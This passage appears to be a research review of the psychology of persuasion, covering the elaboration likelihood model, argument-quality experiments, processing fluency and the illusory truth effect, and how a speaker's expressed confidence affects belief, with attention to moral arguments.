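Petty and Cacioppo (1986) argue in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* that people want their attitudes to be correct but cannot examine every message they meet. The key variable in their model is elaboration, which is how much a reader thinks about the content of a message. It ranges from no thought to checking every argument against what the reader already knows.

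How much people elaborate depends on their motivation and ability. Readers are more motivated when the issue affects them personally or when they enjoy thinking (a trait called need for cognition). They are better able to elaborate when they know something about the subject, can follow the text and aren't distracted. A reader with both motivation and ability takes the "central route". They think about the arguments and move towards the conclusion if their thoughts are mostly favourable, or away from it if they are mostly unfavourable. A reader who lacks either is likely to take the "peripheral route" and go by a cue, such as the speaker's reputation or the number of arguments. If there is no cue, their attitude doesn't change. The two routes are the ends of a scale, and many readers fall in between.

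The model therefore predicts that as elaboration increases, argument quality matters more and cues matter less. Petty and Cacioppo also expect attitudes formed by the central route to last longer, guide behaviour better and hold up better against counterarguments.

Petty and Cacioppo compare the central and peripheral routes to two students taking a multiple-choice exam, one who has studied and works out each answer and one who relies on rules of thumb, such as that "a" is seldom right. The first student will probably do better, but Petty and Cacioppo add that this student may still reason illogically or answer wrongly. Elaboration can also be biased. Someone with a stake in one answer may think hard and produce only thoughts that favour it, so a thoughtful reader can still show belief bias.

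Chaiken (1980) proposed a similar theory, the heuristic-systematic model, in which people either work through a message systematically or rely on simple rules such as "experts can be trusted". In Chaiken's first experiment, people with a high stake in the issue changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two, whether or not they liked the speaker. People with a low stake were swayed by the speaker's likability and not by the number of arguments. O'Keefe explains in *Argumentation studies and dual-process models of persuasion* that the elaboration likelihood model treats the two processes as a trade-off, while in Chaiken's model both can operate at once and their effects can add up or interact.

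### The comprehensive exam experiment

Chaiken's result was not a clean test of the central route, because a listener can notice that there are a lot of arguments without thinking about any of them. In *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) therefore kept the number of arguments the same and varied their quality. They had 145 students at the University of Missouri listen to a recorded speech, supposedly to rate it for broadcast. The speech argued that final-year students should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject to graduate.

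The experiment varied three things. Half the students heard that the university might make the change the following year, when it would affect them, and half that it might do so in ten years. Half were told that the speech came from a report by a local high school class, and half that the report was by the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, led by a Princeton professor. Half heard eight strong arguments and half heard eight weak ones. The same man read every version.

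The students then gave their own opinion of the exam. The table shows their average attitudes on a standardised scale, where 1 is about one standard deviation. Eighteen other students, who heard no speech, averaged −0.18.

| | Expert source | High-school source |
|---|---|---|
| **Exam might affect them, strong arguments** | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| **Exam might affect them, weak arguments** | −0.38 | −0.58 |
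| **Exam ten years away, strong arguments** | 0.40 | −0.12 |
| **Exam ten years away, weak arguments** | 0.25 | −0.64 |

Among students whom the exam might affect, those who heard strong arguments scored on average 1.1 points higher than those who heard weak ones, while the expert source added only 0.1. Among the other students, strong arguments added 0.3 and the expert source 0.7. The model predicts this crossover. The evidence is not very strong, because each group had only about 18 students and one of the two interactions only just reached significance (p < .05).

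Students who remembered more of the arguments did not agree with the speech more, which fits the model's claim that people's thoughts about arguments matter more than their memory of them. Arguments and cues were not fully separate, because argument quality also affected how expert the speaker seemed. Students rated the speaker's qualifications at 7.6 out of 11 after strong arguments and 4.9 after weak ones. This gap was larger than the one between students who believed the report came from experts (6.8) and those who believed it came from a school class (5.7).

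### What made the strong arguments strong

Petty and colleagues used a pretest to choose the arguments, drawing strong ones from a pool that had mostly prompted favourable thoughts in earlier readers and weak ones from a pool that had mostly prompted counterarguments. A "strong" argument was therefore one that people tended to like when they thought about it.

O'Keefe objected in 1990 that this makes part of the theory true by definition. If strong arguments had failed to persuade thoughtful readers, researchers would have concluded that the arguments weren't strong or that the readers weren't thinking. O'Keefe likened reporting that thoughtful readers prefer strong arguments to reporting that "Bachelors have been found to be unmarried" (quoted in *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak' Arguments*, 2002).

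The objection does not refute the whole model, because its predictions could have failed. The definition does not guarantee that people with a personal stake will react like pretest readers who were told to think, or that people without one will be less sensitive to the difference between strong and weak arguments. But given the definition, the exam experiment alone is not evidence that careful readers recognise good reasoning, and Petty and Cacioppo did not intend argument quality to mean that. In their model an argument is any information that helps a person judge what matters to that person. They suggest that rugged scenery in a cigarette advertisement may work as an argument for teenagers who smoke for the image, but only as a cue for older people who don't smoke.

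One strong argument about the exams described a five-year study at Duke University, where undergraduates' average grades had supposedly risen by 31% since the university introduced comprehensive exams, compared with 8% at similar universities without them. Another was that the exams would lead to higher starting salaries. One weak argument was that a friend of the author had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious academic job. Another was that the exam would make students more anxious.

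The Duke argument is clearly better than the one about the friend because it compares many students with a control group. But grades can rise because teachers mark more generously, and on the usual four-point scale a 31% rise would take an average of 3.0 to about 3.9, which should make a careful reader suspicious. Petty and Cacioppo also write that making strong arguments for an experiment may mean fabricating information. If the Duke figures were invented, as seems likely, this example of a "strong" argument is unsound.

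The strong arguments were still better than the weak ones by independent standards. Two judges at Nijmegen, one a lecturer in argumentation, assessed nine strong and nine weak arguments using a list of critical questions, such as whether the evidence had another plausible explanation. About 3% of the answers counted against the strong arguments and 25% against the weak ones. The pretest had evidently picked out better arguments, but this does not show that readers were reacting to what made them better.

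### Desirable consequences and probable ones

Most of the exam arguments claim that the exam would have some consequence. A reader can ask whether that consequence would be good and whether it would happen. Areni and Lutz (1988), in *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model*, found that the usual manipulation of argument quality mixes up these two questions. They called the two properties valence and strength, but "desirability" and "probability" are clearer here because "argument strength" already has another meaning.

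Their participants saw a difference between strong and weak arguments in how desirable the consequences were, but not in how probable they were. The Nijmegen judges, however, found the weak arguments worse on both counts. Ordinary readers probably noticed when a consequence was unattractive but overlooked poor evidence that it would happen.

The Nijmegen researchers then tested this with 60 students. Each student read three arguments for a new oral exam, and the versions promised the same benefits but gave better or worse evidence for them. One weak argument claimed that grades had risen by 34%, but added that the university had replaced all its lectures with tutorials in the same period. In another, a teacher testified that the exam had improved teachers' qualities. The weak evidence for higher salaries was a single example from a hotel and catering school.

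Students who read the weak versions were no less favourable to the exam, even when it was to be introduced at their own university the next year. Only 2 of the 302 thoughts that students wrote down about the text mentioned the faults. With 15 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect on attitudes. The written thoughts are stronger evidence, although some students may have noticed a fault without writing it down.

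In one experiment in *Argument quality and persuasion in the Elaboration Likelihood Model*, Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken varied the desirability of consequences separately from their probability. More desirable consequences made a text more persuasive, but better evidence that they would follow did not. Contrary to the model, this was equally true of readers with a high and a low stake in the issue. The researchers suggest that weaknesses in the evidence are harder to see.

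Moral arguments often have the same structure, such as that we ought to ban something because the ban would reduce suffering. Readers can easily see that less suffering is good, but finding out whether the ban would achieve it takes work. If these results carry over, careful readers will quickly object to an argument whose claimed outcome is bad, but will be much slower to object when the claimed outcome is good and the evidence for it is poor. This is an inference, because the studies used texts about exams and no one in them judged a moral argument.

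### Setting quality by independent criteria

Hoeken, Hornikx and Linders (2020), in *The Importance and Use of Normative Criteria to Manipulate Argument Quality*, examined the weak arguments used in published experiments. Some described less attractive consequences than the strong arguments did, some described consequences that were irrelevant to the participants, and some described bad consequences, which made them arguments against the proposal. Comparing an argument for a proposal with an argument against it will produce a large effect of "quality" that has little to do with reasoning.

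Their alternative is to use normative criteria, standards that come from a theory of good argument and not from readers' reactions. The prediction that careful readers prefer better arguments can then turn out to be false, and researchers know which fault readers missed. Argumentation theorists have lists of critical questions for this purpose, such as whether an expert cited in an argument works in the relevant field.

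One experiment applied such criteria in a study of 237 Americans and 231 Britons. It used claims that people in a pretest had found neither probable nor improbable, so belief bias should have had little influence. One claim was that computer games improve people's sense of direction. The good statistical evidence for it was a study in which 78% of 314 people benefited, and the poor evidence was a study in which 35% of 46 people did. For expert evidence, the good source was a professor of game research and the poor one was a professor of linguistics.

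Good evidence raised people's belief in a claim by 0.32 points on a five-point scale, compared with the same claim without evidence, and poor evidence raised it by 0.15, almost half as much. The difference between good and poor evidence was significant among the British participants but not among the Americans (p = .08). The poor evidence was only relatively poor, since a linguist's opinion about computer games is not worthless. A meta-analysis of this experiment and similar ones from France, Germany, India, the Netherlands and Turkey found an average correlation of .20 between quality and acceptance, across 26 comparisons and 5,052 participants. Quality by these criteria therefore affects belief but explains only about 4% of the variation.

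These readers did better than the Nijmegen students, perhaps because the faults were easier to see. Each argument was a single sentence, and every participant saw good and poor evidence in turn, so a sample of 46 could stand out against one of 314. A fault is probably harder to notice in a long text with nothing to compare it with.

Another approach is to ask whether responsible argumentative practices help or hurt persuasion. *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (O'Keefe, 2002) collected results from meta-analyses of experiments that varied such practices. A positive correlation means the practice made a message more persuasive.

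| Practice | Compared with | Studies | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating the conclusion | Leaving it unstated | 17 | .10 |
| Stating the conclusion in detail | Stating it in general terms | 18 | .10 |
| Naming the sources of information | Not naming them | 13 | .07 |
| Spelling out the supporting argument | Leaving parts implicit | 18 | .14 |
| Refuting objections | Ignoring them | 42 | .08 |
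| Mentioning objections without refuting them | Ignoring them | 65 | −.05 |

O'Keefe concludes that persuaders do not generally have to choose between arguing responsibly and arguing effectively, at least in these basic respects. The effects are small, however, and the practices concern openness more than soundness, since an unsound argument can also state its conclusion, name its sources and answer an objection or two. The last row is less reassuring. O'Keefe regards mentioning an objection without answering it as an evasion, but a writer who admits that a good objection remains unanswered is being honest, and on average seems to be slightly less persuasive as a result.

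### Replications

The elaboration likelihood model also predicts that people who enjoy thinking, described as high in "need for cognition", will respond more to argument quality. Cacioppo, Petty and Morris found this in a 1983 study in which students read strong or weak arguments for comprehensive exams and rated how good and how persuasive the arguments were. Leaving other effects aside, the difference between strong and weak arguments accounted for 59% of the variation in ratings, and its interaction with need for cognition accounted for 17%.

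Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues (2016), in *Many Labs 3*, repeated the experiment with 2,365 students as part of a larger project at 20 universities in the United States and Canada. Strong arguments again got higher ratings, but the difference now accounted for 3.3% of the variation. The interaction with need for cognition was near zero (p = .72). To save time, the researchers had measured need for cognition with six questions instead of the original 34. The shorter scale was less reliable (.67 against .87), which would tend to weaken the interaction, but they thought this was unlikely to have eliminated the effect in such a large sample.

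Petty and Cacioppo suggested possible limitations of the Many Labs 3 replication, and Luttrell, Petty and Xu (2017) tested some of them. They found the original interaction with a revised procedure but not with the Many Labs 3 procedure. Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues (2017), in *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat*, then repeated their study at nine sites with 1,219 participants. The interaction appeared again with the revised procedure, but it was much smaller, with an f² (the variation an effect explains divided by the variation left unexplained) of .025. The f² for the 1983 interaction works out at about .20, eight times as large. Researchers would need roughly 300 participants for an 80% chance of detecting the smaller effect.

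The nine-site study did not find that the revised procedure worked significantly better than the old one (p = .135). The procedure may still matter, because the confidence interval from Many Labs 3 ends at .002, while the revised procedure's starts at .006. On present evidence, people who enjoy thinking are probably somewhat more sensitive to the difference between strong and weak arguments, but much less so than the 1983 experiment suggested.

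Carpenter's 2015 meta-analysis of experiments on argument quality and the model's two types of processing also supports the basic finding that people generally accept high-quality arguments more than low-quality ones. But pooling experiments cannot remove a problem they share, and before the study of Americans and Britons, no published experiment in either country had tested argument quality by the criteria of argumentation theory.

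### What careful readers agree on

O'Keefe found this research reassuring for people who despair of teaching others to argue well, because it suggests that better arguments are sometimes more persuasive. The experiments with normative criteria support a modest version of that claim, that readers find evidence somewhat more believable when it lacks certain visible faults. The experiments with pretested arguments support a different claim, that people who think about a message respond to features that others who think about it also like.

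These claims stop being equivalent when thoughtful people miss the same flaw. If the pretest determines which arguments count as strong, a reader's d′ measures agreement with the pretest readers, and a flaw that everyone misses lowers nobody's score. In the Nijmegen experiment, hardly anyone mentioned that tutorials might explain the better grades, so a pretest on similar students could well have classed that argument as strong.

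The problem is worse for moral arguments, because whether an argument counted as strong would depend on which group pretested it. Suppose researchers pretested the argument that vaccinating children is wrong because it causes them pain. Parents who oppose vaccination might have mostly favourable thoughts about it, which would make it a strong argument, and careful readers from the same community would prefer it to the alternatives. Elsewhere the argument would count as weak, and careful readers would reject it. Both experiments would confirm that careful readers respond to argument quality, although the argument and its false premise were the same in each.

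Evaluators should rely less on cues such as the author's title when they have more time or a stake in the outcome. But this may do much less to help them find a fault in the evidence, or a bad moral premise that they already accept.

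## Processing fluency and the feeling that a claim is true

Psychologists call how easy a text feels to take in its processing fluency, and readers find this harder to ignore than an author's title. Calio, Nadarevic and Musch (2025), in *Assessing the truth effect's reliability and test–retest stability*, quote a standard definition, the "metacognitive experience of ease during information processing" ("metacognitive" means that the experience is about one's own thinking). Clear print, a familiar subject and a good night's sleep all make a text easier to process. People seem to believe claims more when they find them easy to process, even though none of these things makes a claim true.

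### How ease could turn into belief

Schwarz et al. (2021) explain the proposed mechanism in a review of several decades of research. People notice that something is easy or hard to process, but often not why. A text may be difficult because the reader is tired, the lighting is poor or the arguments are incoherent, and all three feel much the same. Readers tend to settle on whichever cause is brought to mind by the question they are asked. The same ease therefore tends to make a sentence seem familiar to someone asked whether they have seen it before, and true to someone asked whether it is true.

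Treating ease of processing as a sign of truth has some basis, because a claim that fits what we already know is easier to process than one that doesn't. The rule fails when the ease comes from something else, such as clear print, and the reader attributes it to the claim. Psychologists call this misattribution.

If this account is right, fluency should stop mattering once readers have another explanation for it. Schwarz et al. cite an experiment in which a hard-to-read font stopped affecting people's choices when they realised the font was causing the difficulty. People should also be able to learn a different rule, and in one experiment, those who had come to associate ease with falsehood showed the opposite of the usual effect. However, Schwarz et al. note that rules learned this way don't seem to carry over to other situations.

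### Colour contrast

Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, varied how easy statements were to read without changing their content. They showed 229 students statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen, some in colours that stood out, such as dark red, and others in paler colours, such as yellow. Students judged the less visible statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the highly visible ones slightly more often. The standardised difference (d) was small, at about 0.13.

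The effect of easy-to-read text on truth judgments may be smaller still. *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments* (Aktepe and Heck, 2025) reports two online studies that varied colour contrast. The studies also tested whether a sudden switch from hard to easy text makes a statement seem truer, since people notice changes more than steady conditions. People read the high-contrast statements faster, which suggests they were easier to read, but neither contrast nor the switch affected truth judgments. Aktepe and Heck then combined their results with the published ones and concluded that the effect may not be as robust as researchers had thought.

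### Repetition

The effect of repetition is much better supported. In a typical experiment, people read a list of obscure statements while doing something unrelated, such as rating how interesting each one is. Later they judge the truth of a mix of old and new statements, and on average they rate the old ones as truer. This is the illusory truth effect, which Hasher and colleagues first reported in 1977.

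*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. An earlier review had found that 96% of studies reported a significant effect, which suggests that some null results went unpublished. After correcting for this, Ye and colleagues estimated the effect at 0.37 standard deviations (plausible range 0.30 to 0.44). At that size, a repeated statement would be rated truer than a comparable new one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if repetition had no effect.

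Most of the gain comes early. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people trivia such as "The gestation period of a giraffe is 425 days" up to 27 times in one session and asked for truth ratings a week later. These are the averages for the 57 people in their second experiment:

| Times seen the week before | 0 | 1 | 9 | 18 | 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
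| Truth rating (1 to 6) | 3.64 | 4.26 | 4.78 | 4.72 | 4.87 |

Seeing a statement once added 0.62 points, the next eight times added 0.52, and a further 18 times added only 0.09.

Hassan and Barber used only true statements, but Ye and colleagues found that the effect of repetition did not differ significantly between true statements (0.46) and false ones (0.33). Repetition therefore seems to act mainly on response bias, much as a believable conclusion does with syllogisms.

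Repetition has a much smaller effect on how true a statement seems if people judge its truth when they first read it. The effect was 0.10 in studies that asked for this judgement, compared with 0.42 after an unrelated task and 0.47 after plain reading. Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025), in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, got the same result whether people had seen a little advertising or a lot. This is encouraging for evaluators, whose job is to judge what they read. But Ye and colleagues cite evidence that the protection wears off after about two days, and an evaluator may meet the same claim again weeks later. General warnings that some statements were false made no reliable difference, but corrections and other signals that a particular statement was false tended to reverse the effect.

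Researchers have found no consistent link between cognitive ability and how much repetition increases a person's belief in a claim. However, Calio and colleagues showed that the usual measures of individual susceptibility are too unreliable to reveal one.

### Whether knowledge protects the reader

Fazio and colleagues found in 2015 that repetition increased belief even in statements that contradicted what participants knew. This challenged early researchers' assumption that repetition matters only when people don't know the answer. In their review *The illusory truth effect*, Udry and Barber (2024) accept that repetition increases belief even in implausible claims and claims that contradict prior knowledge.

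Fazio and colleagues also compared two models of what happens when someone judges a statement. In the "knowledge first" model, people search their memory and rely on fluency only if they find nothing. In the "fluency first" model, a feeling of ease can settle the matter before they consult their memory. Let K be the chance that a person retrieves the relevant knowledge, F the chance that fluency decides, and G the chance of guessing "true" when nothing else decides. For a false statement, the chance of answering "true" is

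knowledge first: (1 − K) × [F + (1 − F) × G]

fluency first: F + (1 − F) × (1 − K) × G

Suppose someone has a 90% chance of knowing that a statement is false (K = 0.9) and answers "true" on half of their guesses (G = 0.5). If repetition raises their chance of relying on fluency (F) from 0.1 to 0.3, their chance of wrongly answering "true" rises from 5.5% to 6.5% in the knowledge-first model and from 14.5% to 33.5% in the fluency-first model. The models' predictions differ most for statements that people are very likely to know are false.

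Fazio and colleagues' data favoured the fluency-first model, but *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) disputes this, pointing out that the original knowledge-first model could not give separate estimates of F and G. When the researchers fixed this problem and reanalysed seven older data sets, the two models did about equally well. In a new experiment, 198 people judged true statements, plausible falsehoods and obvious falsehoods. Repetition had an effect of 0.37 on the true statements, 0.25 on the plausible falsehoods and 0.17 on the obvious ones. The knowledge-first model fitted these results well and the fluency-first model did not.

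Their second experiment gave less clear results. Before each statement, 126 people in Freiburg saw either a helpful hint or an irrelevant one. One helpful hint, "Helicopters require fuel while gliders do not", came before the claim that a helicopter is an aircraft without an engine. The helpful hints made people far more accurate but did not shrink the effect of repetition. The knowledge-first model fitted the data better than its rival but still departed significantly from them.

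Clear-cut knowledge probably reduces the effect of repetition without always removing it. It's unclear how this applies to moral claims. A firm conviction that cruelty is wrong may protect a reader from the effect as much as knowing a fact does, but people often have no settled view of the general principles that moral arguments rely on.

### Whether fluency is the cause

Repetition could make statements seem true for a reason other than ease of processing. According to the referential theory, people judge a statement by how coherently its parts are linked in memory. Reading that the zipper was invented in Norway links "zipper" and "Norway", so the combination seems more coherent the next time. On this view, the stronger links make the statement easier to process and also help make it seem true.

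The weak results for colour contrast seem to count against the theory that ease alone makes claims feel true, since contrast makes reading easier without linking any ideas. But a reviewer warned in the *Peer Review File* for the 2026 meta-analysis against concluding that one kind of fluency matters more than another. Comparing contrast with repetition is fair only if both are known to produce the same feeling of ease. Ye and colleagues don't claim to settle the matter. Paraphrased statements produced at least as large an effect as word-for-word repetition, which fits both theories.

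*Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect* (2026) uses response times to separate several possible causes of the effect. In its model, a person gathers evidence until there is enough to answer "true" or "false". Repetition could speed up reading, start the person closer to "true", or make evidence for "true" build up faster. The paper concludes that it does all three to some degree. In one experiment, 81 people judged one-word answers to questions. Repeated questions took less time to read and made people readier to say "true", but repetition did not make the evidence build up faster once the answer appeared. Part of the effect therefore seems to be a simple readiness to agree.

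### Opinions and moral judgments

The effect might apply only to factual claims, since it is odd to call an opinion "true". Many writers have cited a 1989 experiment by Arkes and colleagues as evidence that it also applies to opinions, but the experiment did not test opinions separately, and the relevant result was not statistically significant.

*That's just like, your opinion, man* (2023) tested whether repetition makes opinions seem truer, in three experiments with 552 people. Some statements were general opinions, such as "The refrigerator was the greatest invention of the 1700s", and others were about social and political questions. When people first sorted the statements by topic, they later rated repeated statements, including opinions, as truer than new ones. When they first had to say whether each statement was a fact or an opinion, repetition did not raise the ratings of statements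 they had labelled opinions, and it lowered the ratings of general opinions.

Ye and colleagues found that repetition had an average effect of 0.31 on truth ratings for statements nobody can verify, including opinions, but with only 12 results the plausible range was wide (0.12 to 0.49). They left out studies that asked how much people agreed with or believed a statement. Someone may rate "Competition in schools is bad for young children" as truer the second time without changing their view of schools, so these results are weak evidence that repetition persuades people of moral claims.

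Reading about an act repeatedly can make it seem less wrong. In *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical*, Pillai, Fazio and Effron sent 607 Americans five headlines a day by text message for 15 days. Some were invented reports of corporate wrongdoing, such as one about a cosmetics company harming animals. On the sixteenth day, people rated eight invented headlines they had seen before and eight new ones on scales from 0 to 100. They rated the wrongdoing in the repeated headlines as slightly less unethical (79.4 against 80.9) and the headlines as more likely to be true (51.1 against 47.3).

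The moral effect was about half as large as in earlier laboratory experiments (0.12 standard deviations against 0.25). Pillai and colleagues explain the effect mainly by people feeling less angry about wrongdoing they had read about before. This drop in anger accounted statistically for most of the effect, although such an analysis cannot prove that reduced anger was the cause. The repeated acts also seemed somewhat less unusual.

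The field experiment supports the laboratory findings in a more natural setting, but it isn't an independent replication. Effron also ran the laboratory studies, and the team chose headlines that had already produced the effect there. If the finding holds, repetition could affect two premises in a moral argument in opposite ways. "The company tested its products on animals" would seem more likely to be true, while "Testing products on animals is seriously wrong" might seem less convincing. This is only an inference, because the experiment did not test arguments.

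### Whether hard-to-read text makes people reason better

If ease makes people less critical, difficulty might make them more careful. The idea is attractive because changing a font is an easy way to make text harder to read. Alter, Oppenheimer and colleagues reported in 2007 that difficulty did make people more careful. In one experiment, 41 people solved syllogisms in a font that was either easy or hard to read. Those with the hard font got 64% of the moderately difficult problems right, compared with 42% for those with the easy font, an effect of 0.64 standard deviations. In another experiment, a hard font seemed to help people with short puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong.

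Larger studies did not confirm that a hard-to-read font improves reasoning. In Many Labs 2, a 2018 project in which laboratories around the world repeated well-known experiments, Klein and colleagues gave the syllogism task to nearly 7,000 people. Those who read the hard font did slightly worse, but the difference was not significant (effect size −0.03). Meyer and colleagues pooled the original puzzle experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it and found no effect on the number of correct answers. The hard font slowed people down a little, but there was no sign that the extra time improved their thinking.

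An ugly font is therefore unlikely to help evaluators find bad arguments. Fluency could still affect belief, because these studies counted correct answers. A font that made readers slightly more willing to accept every argument, valid or not, could leave their overall accuracy unchanged.

### Easy sentences and clear arguments

An argument can be easy to read without being clear. Readers may take in its sentences without effort and still be unable to identify its premises, its conclusion or the step between them. "Hurting children is wrong, and injections hurt children" is very easy to read. It sounds convincing partly because "hurt" suggests cruelty in the first half and a moment's pain in the second. A clearer version is "Every act that causes a child any pain, for whatever reason, is wrong, and injections cause children pain." This sentence is clumsier, but its false premise is much easier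 to spot.

Making a text easier to read can therefore help the reader or hide a fault, depending on what the editor removes. Cutting a tangled clause usually helps, but cutting a qualification or an awkward premise makes the text smoother while leaving the reader less to check.

There is not much evidence on how fluency affects judgments of whole arguments, because most of the experiments used single sentences. In the best-known work on rhyme, McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (2000) asked people how accurately sayings described human behaviour. People rated "What sobriety conceals, alcohol reveals" as more accurate than a version ending in "unmasks". The difference shrank when they were told to separate a saying's claim from how well it was worded, as the misattribution account predicts. But sayings contain no reasons, so the result is weak evidence on whether rhyme makes a bad argument more convincing.

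In two experiments, Moons, Mackie and Garcia-Marques (2009) had people read persuasive arguments once or twice. Repetition increased agreement with both weak and strong arguments among people who thought little about the content, but it did not increase agreement with weak arguments among people who thought harder. This matches the elaboration likelihood model's prediction that cues matter less when people think more.

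In a study that Hassan and Barber describe, Koch and Zerback put the claim that microcredit had reduced poverty in emerging nations into a newspaper interview one, three, five or seven times. Repetition made the claim more believable, but it also made readers suspect that the speaker was trying to persuade them, and they trusted the speaker less. A reader who notices the repetition within one interview can easily explain why the claim feels familiar, but someone who meets it in seven separate texts may not be able to.

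## Expressed confidence as a sign of accuracy

Readers usually notice when an author claims to be certain, though they seldom notice how easily they are taking in a text. Confidence is a useful sign of accuracy if people who are sure of something tend to be right about it. But confidence is easy to fake, and psychologists have disagreed about how well listeners protect themselves against false confidence.

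### Two views of confident speakers

Price and Stone (2004) used the term "confidence heuristic" for people's tendency to assume that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often, unaware that Thomas and McFadyen had used it in 1995 for much the same idea. In Price and Stone's experiment, two advisers predicted whether shares would rise or fall. They always agreed on the direction, and both were right 18 times out of 24, but one stated 15 percentage points more confidence each time. People saw the results, and the more moderate adviser's percentages were closer to the true odds, but they still preferred the more confident adviser.

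In 2007 and 2008, Tenney and colleagues proposed a rival view, the calibration hypothesis, which holds that listeners presume a speaker is well calibrated until they see evidence to the contrary. A well-calibrated speaker sounds sure when they are right and unsure when they are wrong. Tenney and colleagues asked people to assess imaginary eyewitnesses and found that an error damaged a confident witness's credibility far more than a hesitant one's.

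Both views predict that a confident speaker will be more persuasive as long as nobody can tell who is right. They differ on what happens after the speaker makes a mistake.

### Partners who know more

Thomas and McFadyen argued that relying on confidence works well when speaker and listener want the same outcome and people sound only as sure as their information warrants. *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (Pulford, Colman and colleagues, 2018) tested this in three experiments with pairs of students. On most trials, one partner had much better evidence than the other. Both earned 40p if they chose the correct answer, 20p if they chose the same wrong answer and nothing if their answers differed, so neither had a reason to bluff.

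In the first experiment, the students worked in pairs and tried to pick a culprit from nine photographs. One partner had a good computer-made likeness of the culprit and the other had a poor one. They could talk for up to two minutes but couldn't see each other's picture. In the other two experiments, the students judged which of two shapes was closer in size to a third.

| | Faces (56 students) | Shapes (82 students) | Shapes, half the pairs by instant message (78 students) |
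|---|---|---|---|
| Both chose the correct answer | 61% | 86% | 85% |
| Both chose the same wrong answer | 32% | 8% | 10% |
| Chose differently | 7% | 6% | 6% |

In a pilot study, people with a poor likeness of the culprit picked the right person 7% of the time if they worked alone and 60% of the time if they had talked to a better-informed partner. In all three experiments, students felt more confident when they had the better evidence. It made no difference whether pairs talked face to face or typed messages, so tone of voice and facial expression do not seem to be essential.

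The better-informed partner prevailed less often with faces than with shapes. Pulford and colleagues suggest that people rely less on confidence when they can put their reasons into words, for example by describing a hairstyle or the shape of a mouth. If so, confidence might matter less for moral arguments, which consist of reasons. But the face task was harder, with nine options instead of two, and even people with a good likeness often chose the wrong face. The experiments can't separate these explanations.

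Confidence did not always come from knowledge. In the third experiment, more dominant and less open-minded students were better at persuading their partners when their own evidence was weak. Students who suggested an answer first also persuaded their partners more often. Going first was usually a sign of strong evidence, since students with strong evidence did so on 73% of trials, but it correlated with persuasion about as much for students with weak evidence (.43) as for those with strong evidence (.40).

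These results show that when partners shared a goal, the one who knew more usually prevailed. They are weaker evidence that confidence was the reason, because the researchers varied the evidence, not the confidence. The heuristic is also not meant for cases where the speaker gains by misleading the listener, such as a used-car dealer praising a car.

### Advisers who are confident and wrong

In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) tested the effect of confidence separately from that of accuracy. In their first study, 184 people guessed strangers' weights from photographs, and accurate guesses improved their chance of winning $100. Each person received advice from an imaginary adviser who had supposedly seen full-body pictures. Some advisers were about 95% confident and others about 30%. For the first five photographs, half of the advisers at each confidence level were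 always right and half were always wrong, and participants saw the true weight after each guess. Afterwards, they rated their adviser's credibility from 1 to 5.

| | Confident adviser | Unsure adviser |
|---|---|---|
| **Always right** | 4.00 | 3.67 |
| **Always wrong** | 2.23 | 2.84 |

As the calibration hypothesis predicts, people gave their lowest ratings to advisers who were confident and wrong. The researchers also measured how far people moved towards the advice, dividing the change in each person's estimate by the distance between their first estimate and the adviser's. A score of 1 means adopting the advice completely. People moved further towards accurate advisers' estimates (0.84) than towards inaccurate ones (0.54), and the adviser's confidence made no significant difference.

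Confidence mattered much more in the second study, where 377 people did the same task under three conditions. Some learned for free whether the adviser had been right, some never learned, and some could find out by giving up one of their lottery tickets for the prize. These are the average movements towards the advice:

| | Confident adviser | Unsure adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free feedback | 0.72 | 0.63 |
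| No feedback | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| Feedback for sale | 0.77 | 0.54 |

The difference in the first row was not statistically significant, but those in the other two rows were. People who never learned the answers followed confident advisers much more closely than unsure ones, although both were wrong equally often.

Offering feedback for sale did not solve the problem, because people were less likely to check advisers who sounded sure. Only 35% of people with a confident adviser ever bought feedback, compared with 53% of those with an unsure one. Among people who bought none, confident advisers had about twice the influence of unsure ones (0.83 against 0.42). Among those who bought feedback, there was no difference, though people who chose to buy it may have been more careful to begin with.

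People followed confident advisers more than their credibility ratings would suggest. When feedback was for sale, people did not rate confident advisers as significantly more credible than unsure ones, yet they moved further towards the confident advisers' advice. Without feedback, confident advisers who were right got a credibility rating of 3.54, well below the 4.41 they got when people could see they were right, but people followed them about equally closely in both cases. A study that measured only how much people trusted a confident adviser would have underestimated the adviser's influence.

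Price and Stone's participants also had feedback, but still preferred the more confident adviser. Sah and colleagues point out that those participants had no money at stake and that the two advisers' confidence differed by only 15 points. The overconfident adviser was also usually right. Listeners seem to penalize confidence after obvious errors, but may not penalize an adviser who exaggerates only slightly.

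### Why moral questions resemble the case without feedback

Someone who reads a confident argument that eating meat is wrong will not soon learn whether it was sound. Sah and colleagues note that matters of opinion rarely have clear criteria for judging whether advice was right. If their results carry over, a confident moral author should have more influence than a hesitant one and should seldom be penalized for mistakes, because readers never see an undisputed error.

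This is an inference, and there are reasons to expect a smaller effect for moral arguments. Participants in the weight experiments got only a number from their adviser, while the reader of a moral argument can examine the reasons and compare the conclusion with their own convictions. On the other hand, confidence is informative only if confident authors are right more often, and readers have no way to establish this for moral arguments.

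Checking the factual premises of a moral argument, such as the claim that a ban would reduce suffering, takes effort, so these premises resemble the condition in which feedback was for sale. The buying figures suggest that readers would be least likely to check them when the author sounded sure, which is when an unsupported claim could do the most harm.

### Listeners who distrust certainty

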